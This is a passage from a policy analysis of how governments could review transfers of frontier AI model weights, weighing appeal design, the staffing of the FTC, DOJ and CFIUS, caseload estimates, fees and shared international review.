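A compromise would treat the reviewer's silence as approval for short-form filings and as a single one-month extension for full ones. After the extension, the reviewer would have to approve the transfer or refuse it with reasons. On the invented figures used earlier, another month's wait for the $2 billion license costs society about $44 million and prevents about $80 million of expected harm if the reviewer has an even chance of recognizing a harmful deal. For short-form filings, where perhaps one transfer in 500 would be equally harmful, the same wait prevents only about $8 million of expected harm.

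Foreign investment law offers a limited model for the appeal. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But the law does not allow courts to review the President's decision itself, so a company that wins on procedure may still have to give up the business.

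A transfer law could give judges a larger role. They may have to defer to officials on secret evidence about what a buyer intends, but with help from technical experts they can examine whether the buyer's security meets a published standard. The appeal would also have to be fast. If the license in (c) loses half its value every six months, it would lose three-quarters during a one-year appeal and about a fifth during a 60-day appeal. The weights would have to stay with the developer during the appeal, because a ruling against the buyer would do little once the buyer had a copy.

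## Whether reviewers have the capacity

Written reasons, firm deadlines and a 60-day appeal all require enough staff. American merger officials receive about 2,000 filings a year and look closely at only a few dozen. CFIUS handles far fewer cases but looks closely at a much larger share of them, and it has had trouble keeping to its timetable since late 2025. Whether either could also review model transfers depends on how many there are and how many need more than a quick look.

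### What existing reviewers handle

Companies reported 2,006 deals under the HSR Act in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies opened at least a preliminary investigation in 189 cases and issued second requests in 41. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 207 full notices and 140 declarations, which are shorter filings, for 2025. The British figures below come from the government's annual report for 2024/25.

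| Reviewer | Filings | In-depth reviews | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Justice Department, year to September 2025 | 2,006 deals | 41 second requests | 18 enforcement actions, two of them against unreported deals |
| CFIUS, 2025 | 207 notices and 140 declarations | 114 investigations | 15 notices cleared with mitigation; two presidential decisions |
| UK national security review, year to March 2025 | 1,143 notifications | 56 call-ins | 17 final orders |

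About 2% of HSR deals lead to an in-depth review, compared with 55% of full CFIUS notices. Because most CFIUS filings are voluntary, companies tend to submit deals they expect to worry officials, whereas most HSR filings concern harmless deals.

The HSR system can handle this volume because most filings take little staff time. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 17 staff for premerger notification, or one for every 118 deals, and 224 for merger enforcement. The actual numbers are probably lower now, because the FTC based that budget on its 2025 funding, and Congress has since cut its funding from $425.7 million to $383.6 million. The agency had requested the lower amount in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, when it planned to reduce its competition staff from 600 to 549. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, 25 of those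 51 posts would have come from the premerger office and merger enforcement. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he now wants the money back, partly to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has shrunk too. Its budget papers show the equivalent of 787 full-time staff in 2025 and 721 in 2026, and request 741 for 2027 (DOJ Antitrust Division). The same staff also prosecute price-fixing and sue monopolists.

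The division's computers also slow its work. Companies under investigation gave the division 343 terabytes of data in fiscal 2025, more than twice as much as two years earlier, according to the DOJ Antitrust Division's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Lawyers often wait several weeks before they can read what a company has sent, and the division's leaders meet regularly to decide which documents to load next. A transfer reviewer with a 30-day deadline could not work this way, so it would need a short, fixed set of documents that an official could start reading on the first day.

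### What happened when filings doubled

The merger boom of 2021 and 2022 gives some idea of how the agencies handle a heavier workload. Deals that could have received a second request rose from 1,580 in fiscal 2020 to 3,413 in 2021 and 3,029 in 2022. The agencies issued second requests in 1.8% of such deals in the two boom years, compared with 2.6% over the other eight years from 2016 to 2025. At the usual rate they would have issued about 169 second requests, but they issued 113.

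The FTC nearly doubled its second requests, from 23 in 2020 to 43 in 2021. But the Justice Department issued 23 in 2021 and 22 in 2022, slightly below its average of 24 over the previous five years, possibly because it could not take on more.

The lower rate could have another explanation. The boom included many purchases by investment funds and blank-check companies (shell companies that raise money to buy a business), which often owned nothing that competed with their targets. If the additional deals were mostly harmless, a well-staffed agency would also have had a lower rate. The Justice Department also issued only 11 second requests in 2023, when filings were low, so capacity alone doesn't determine how many it issues. The public record is of limited help in choosing between these explanations, because the agencies explained only a fraction of the in-depth investigations they closed in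 2025, according to the law firm Akin (2026).

The boom more clearly slowed down the easy cases. In February 2021 the agencies stopped granting early termination, which lets harmless deals close before the 30-day waiting period ends, and gave the volume of filings as one reason. In fiscal 2022 they granted five of 1,345 requests. They resumed granting it in 2025 and approved 265 requests that year.

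In August 2021 the FTC also began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to expire, warning that it had not finished investigating and that they would close their deals at their own risk. This is a tolerable way to handle a backlog of ordinary mergers, because the agency can still sue after they close. But a buyer of model weights who got such a letter would have the files by the next day, before the agency had finished investigating.

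### Limits on demanding information

A better first filing could save reviewers time, which was one reason for the longer HSR form that took effect on 10 February 2025. The average time to fill in the form rose from 37 hours to 105, and companies seem to have hurried to file before the change. They reported 213 deals that February and 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024.

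The federal court in Texas that struck the form down on 12 February 2026 found that the FTC had not shown the extra information to be "necessary and appropriate" for spotting unlawful mergers. According to Greenberg Traurig, the court also called the rule arbitrary because the agency had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed a threefold increase in cost. The FTC appealed. Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports that in May the appeals court paused the case until 31 December 2026 to give the agencies time to write a replacement.

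The FTC and DOJ still consider the old form, now nearly 50 years old, insufficient for modern mergers. There is weak evidence that the new form helped. The share of deals with second requests fell from 3.0% in fiscal 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, as one would expect if reviewers got some answers earlier from better filings. But an administration friendlier to mergers took office three weeks before the form took effect, and that alone could explain the drop.

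Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* points out that officials can still ask companies to provide similar information voluntarily during the first 30 days, or demand it in a second request. Both options take time. If a transfer reviewer had to request the buyer's security plan after the filing, the parties could spend most of the first month arguing about what to include. A legislature could avoid the delay and a lawsuit like the one in Texas by listing the required documents in the statute.

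The Justice Department has tried to shorten its in-depth reviews without adding staff. In July 2026 it introduced targeted second requests, along with new standard timing terms that lawyers at Paul Weiss described in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* as a commercially friendly step. Asking first for the documents most likely to settle the matter would suit model transfers well. In many cases the first document would be the list of people who will be able to read the weights, which an official could compare with the seller's list in an afternoon.

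### CFIUS after the shutdowns

CFIUS has more relevant experience than the merger agencies because it already considers who can access sensitive technology. It is also fairly quick by its own figures, clearing 67% of the filings it handled in 2025 within the first 30 days for a declaration or 45 days for a notice.

Those figures exclude days when CFIUS suspended its deadlines because government funding had lapsed. Funding lapsed for the whole government from 1 October to 12 November 2025, for the Treasury and several other departments from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and for parts of the Department of Homeland Security from 14 February to 30 April. CFIUS suspended its deadlines each time, for more than 120 days in total. If it accepted a declaration on 21 September 2025 and used its full 30 days, the parties got their answer on 3 December, 73 days later, but the statistics count only 30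 days. Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026) warns clients that the official timing figures may understate the wait for this reason.

In the longest suspension, every CFIUS case stopped for 76 days because a budget dispute led Congress to stop funding parts of one department. HSR waiting periods, by contrast, kept running through the autumn shutdown. Neither approach would be safe for model transfers. If the clock kept running and silence counted as approval, weights would be transferred without review while the office was unstaffed. If the clock stopped, a developer short of cash might fail while it waited. A transfer office would be better off with its own funding, available from year to year, so that a budget dispute did not close it.

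Covington reports that the funding lapse that ended in April 2026 left a substantial backlog. CFIUS still handles easy cases on time, but complicated ones have slowed, especially those that need mitigation agreements. The firm also blames the delays on the loss of experienced career staff and on a growing list of other security programs, including controls on American investment abroad and on foreign technology in cars, that need the same few people. Senior officials at some agencies have reopened questions late in a case, and have occasionally asked companies to withdraw and refile deals that seemed close to approval.

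Reviewers may get more work. The White House said in an August 2026 strategy that it would try to expand the range of critical technologies that CFIUS covers and to monitor some foreign investments in new facilities.

CFIUS has also struggled to check on deals after approving them. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, but its members made only 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. At that rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years. Paul, Weiss attributes the drop to the shutdowns, while Covington thinks staff losses, other duties and early limits on travel and spending were more likely causes. Either way, visits that infrequent would be far from enough to check compliance with conditions on a frontier model.

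Even CFIUS's short form, the declaration, takes longer than a law on AI model transfers could allow. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 6.87 days to accept a declaration and another 30.1 days to respond, which was the whole assessment period. It cleared 92 of the 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. If the law set a waiting period of a few days for short-form filings, that period would normally end before CFIUS had accepted the form.

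### Who could assess a model and its new holder

A reviewer of model transfers needs to know how dangerous the model is, whether the buyer can protect it and who the buyer really is. The skills needed to find this out are spread across different offices.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. It is small compared with the merger agencies. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024, while the FTC's antitrust work cost $218 million in fiscal 2025. Still, a few transfers a year would not add much to its workload, because CAISI will often have tested the model before release and would only need to check what had changed.

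The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research policy and promoting the use of AI. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, but neither it nor the UK institute reviews corporate deals.

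Experience testing models does little to prepare someone to judge a buyer's security. A specialist who can measure whether a model finds software vulnerabilities may know little about how a company stores its decryption keys, screens its employees or detects intruders. Military agencies, intelligence agencies and private security firms have people who assess these things, and the successor test would depend on them more than on CAISI.

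CFIUS has access to intelligence about foreign buyers and has started to hire technical staff. In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis with scientists, engineers and data specialists. The law firm HSF Kramer expects more detailed technical questions as a result, including in AI deals. CFIUS's annual report gives no staff numbers in its section on hiring, so it is hard to say whether the new office could examine a frontier developer's security or would only have time to advise the lawyers handling the case.

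Officials may also not consult the experts the government already has. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Commerce sent its first letter to Anthropic without interagency review, which would mean that specialists in other departments, such as at the National Security Agency, had no formal part in the decision, though some may have given informal advice. Commerce could have consulted CAISI, which is in its own department. A transfer law could require the reviewer to get a written technical assessment before refusing a transfer, and to share the unclassified part with the parties.

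### An estimate of the caseload

The number of transfers a year is roughly

N = D × t,

where D is the number of developers with a model above 10^26 operations and t is the average number of notifiable transfers each of them makes in a year. The three models on Epoch AI's list came from only two companies, but the list probably misses some, so ten developers is a reasonable guess for planning.

The value of t depends almost entirely on the definition of a transfer of control. A narrow definition would cover sales of a developer, sales of a model's weights, and licenses that give another company a full copy of the weights to use as its own, as in (a), (b) and (c). If each developer made one such deal every two years, reviewers would see five a year.

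A broad definition would also cover investments that come with technical access or a say over the model, moving the model to subsidiaries or hosts that can read the weights, and readable copies on customers' own machines, such as the hospital group's. There is no public count of these arrangements, so the figures below are guesses. The last figure could be far too low if selling copies for private data centers becomes a normal business.

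| Type of transfer | Per developer each year | For ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company or the weights, or a license with a full copy | 0.5 | 5 |
| Investment with technical access or a say over the model | 2 | 20 |
| Move to a subsidiary or host that can read the weights | 4 | 40 |
| Readable copy on a customer's own machines | 10 | 100 |
| Total under the broad definition | 16.5 | 165 |

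The FTC's figures give an upper limit for the work in a full review. If its 224 merger enforcement staff had worked only on second requests in fiscal 2025, each of the agency's 20 requests would have taken about 11 staff-years. But the staff also handled 97 preliminary investigations and several lawsuits, and a transfer review would involve fewer documents, so five staff-years per full review seems a generous estimate. Reviewing a short form might take one person two weeks.

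Under the narrow definition, all five transfers would get a full review, which would take 25 people. The broad definition would add 160 transfers that start with a short form, and staffing would depend on how many of those went on to a full review. If 2% did, as with HSR filings, the office would need about 47 people. If 26% did, the share of declarations for which CFIUS asked for a full notice in 2025, it would need about 239, more than the FTC lists for all its merger enforcement.

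Reading the 160 short forms takes only about six people in either case. Nearly all the extra staff would work on full reviews of transfers that looked routine at first, so the broad definition is workable only if officials can confidently let most of those transfers proceed without a full review. Clear security standards would help, because an official could compare a hospital's storage arrangements with a published list instead of starting an inquiry.

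Present staff could probably handle the cases that fall under the narrow definition. Five cases would add about 2% to the number of notices CFIUS receives, or 12% to the number of second requests. The office would still need to borrow or hire security specialists, and the backlog at CFIUS is a reason to be cautious about giving the same people even five more difficult cases. Present staff could not handle the broad definition, which would raise the number of filings at CFIUS by almost half. The filings about customers' machines would also be of a kind CFIUS has never had to examine.

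These deals are unlikely to arrive at random, so a small office could have several open at once even if the yearly average is low. If five cases a year did arrive at random and each took two months, the office would have less than one open at a time on average, and three or more only about 5% of the time. But if investors lost confidence in AI, several developers could run out of money and try to sell their models in the same quarter. Those sales would also be the most urgent, and the sellers would have the fewest staff left to guard the files.

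More developers will cross 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. Unless the law raised or replaced that threshold, thirty such developers would make 15 transfers a year under the narrow definition and 495 under the broad one.

### Fees, outside evaluators and pooled review

Filing fees already bring in more than American merger review costs. The agencies collected $564.4 million in fiscal 2025, about $102 million more than the combined cost of the FTC's antitrust work and the entire DOJ Antitrust Division. But the fees don't automatically pay for staff, because Congress decides how much of the money the agencies may spend. The Antitrust Division complains that it could not use $49.2 million of its share that year, and its staff fell the following year.

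Fees would work less well for an office that handles five cases a year. At the FTC's requested budget of about $361,000 per employee, which includes rent and computers, 25 people would cost $9 million a year. Under the 2026 HSR fee scale, a $20 billion sale would bring in $2.46 million and a $2 billion license $440,000. If the five cases were one such sale, three such licenses and a bankruptcy sale with the fee waived, fees would total about $3.8 million. Without the large sale, the total would drop to $1.3 million, though the office would need nearly the same staff.

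A yearly charge on developers would provide steadier funding. If ten developers split $9 million equally, each would pay $900,000, a trivial amount for companies that spend billions on training. Setting the charge in proportion to revenue would reduce it for smaller laboratories. The law should also let the office keep money it doesn't spend in quiet years, so that it can cover busy years and keep working through a government shutdown.

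Hiring outside evaluators is the obvious way to handle an uneven workload. Full-time specialists in breaking into computer systems would be expensive and have too little to do when the office had only one open case, but the office could pay a few firms to be available at a week's notice. It would have to arrange their security clearances in advance, because those can take months. Ensuring independence would be harder, because the firms that know most about protecting frontier models are likely to have frontier developers as customers, or to want them. The office could bar a firm from any case involving a recent client, but because there are few qualified firms and few developers, this might sometimes leave nobody to hire.

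Governments could also share the work. American and British testers jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. Merger officials also cooperate regularly. The FTC worked with 16 foreign authorities on 30 matters in fiscal 2025. When Synopsys bought Ansys, another maker of engineering software, for $35 billion, British, European, Japanese and South Korean officials each reviewed the deal and found that the American remedy met their concerns.

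For a model transfer, one team could test the model and inspect the buyer's data center, and every government involved could use the results. This would save the most effort for smaller countries, which may have nobody able to do either job. Intelligence about the buyer is much harder to pool. An American agency may be unwilling to tell even a close ally how it learned that an investor answers to a foreign ministry, and two governments may disagree about whether that investor is a threat. Each government would therefore make its own decision, and the parties could not move the weights until the last government had finished.
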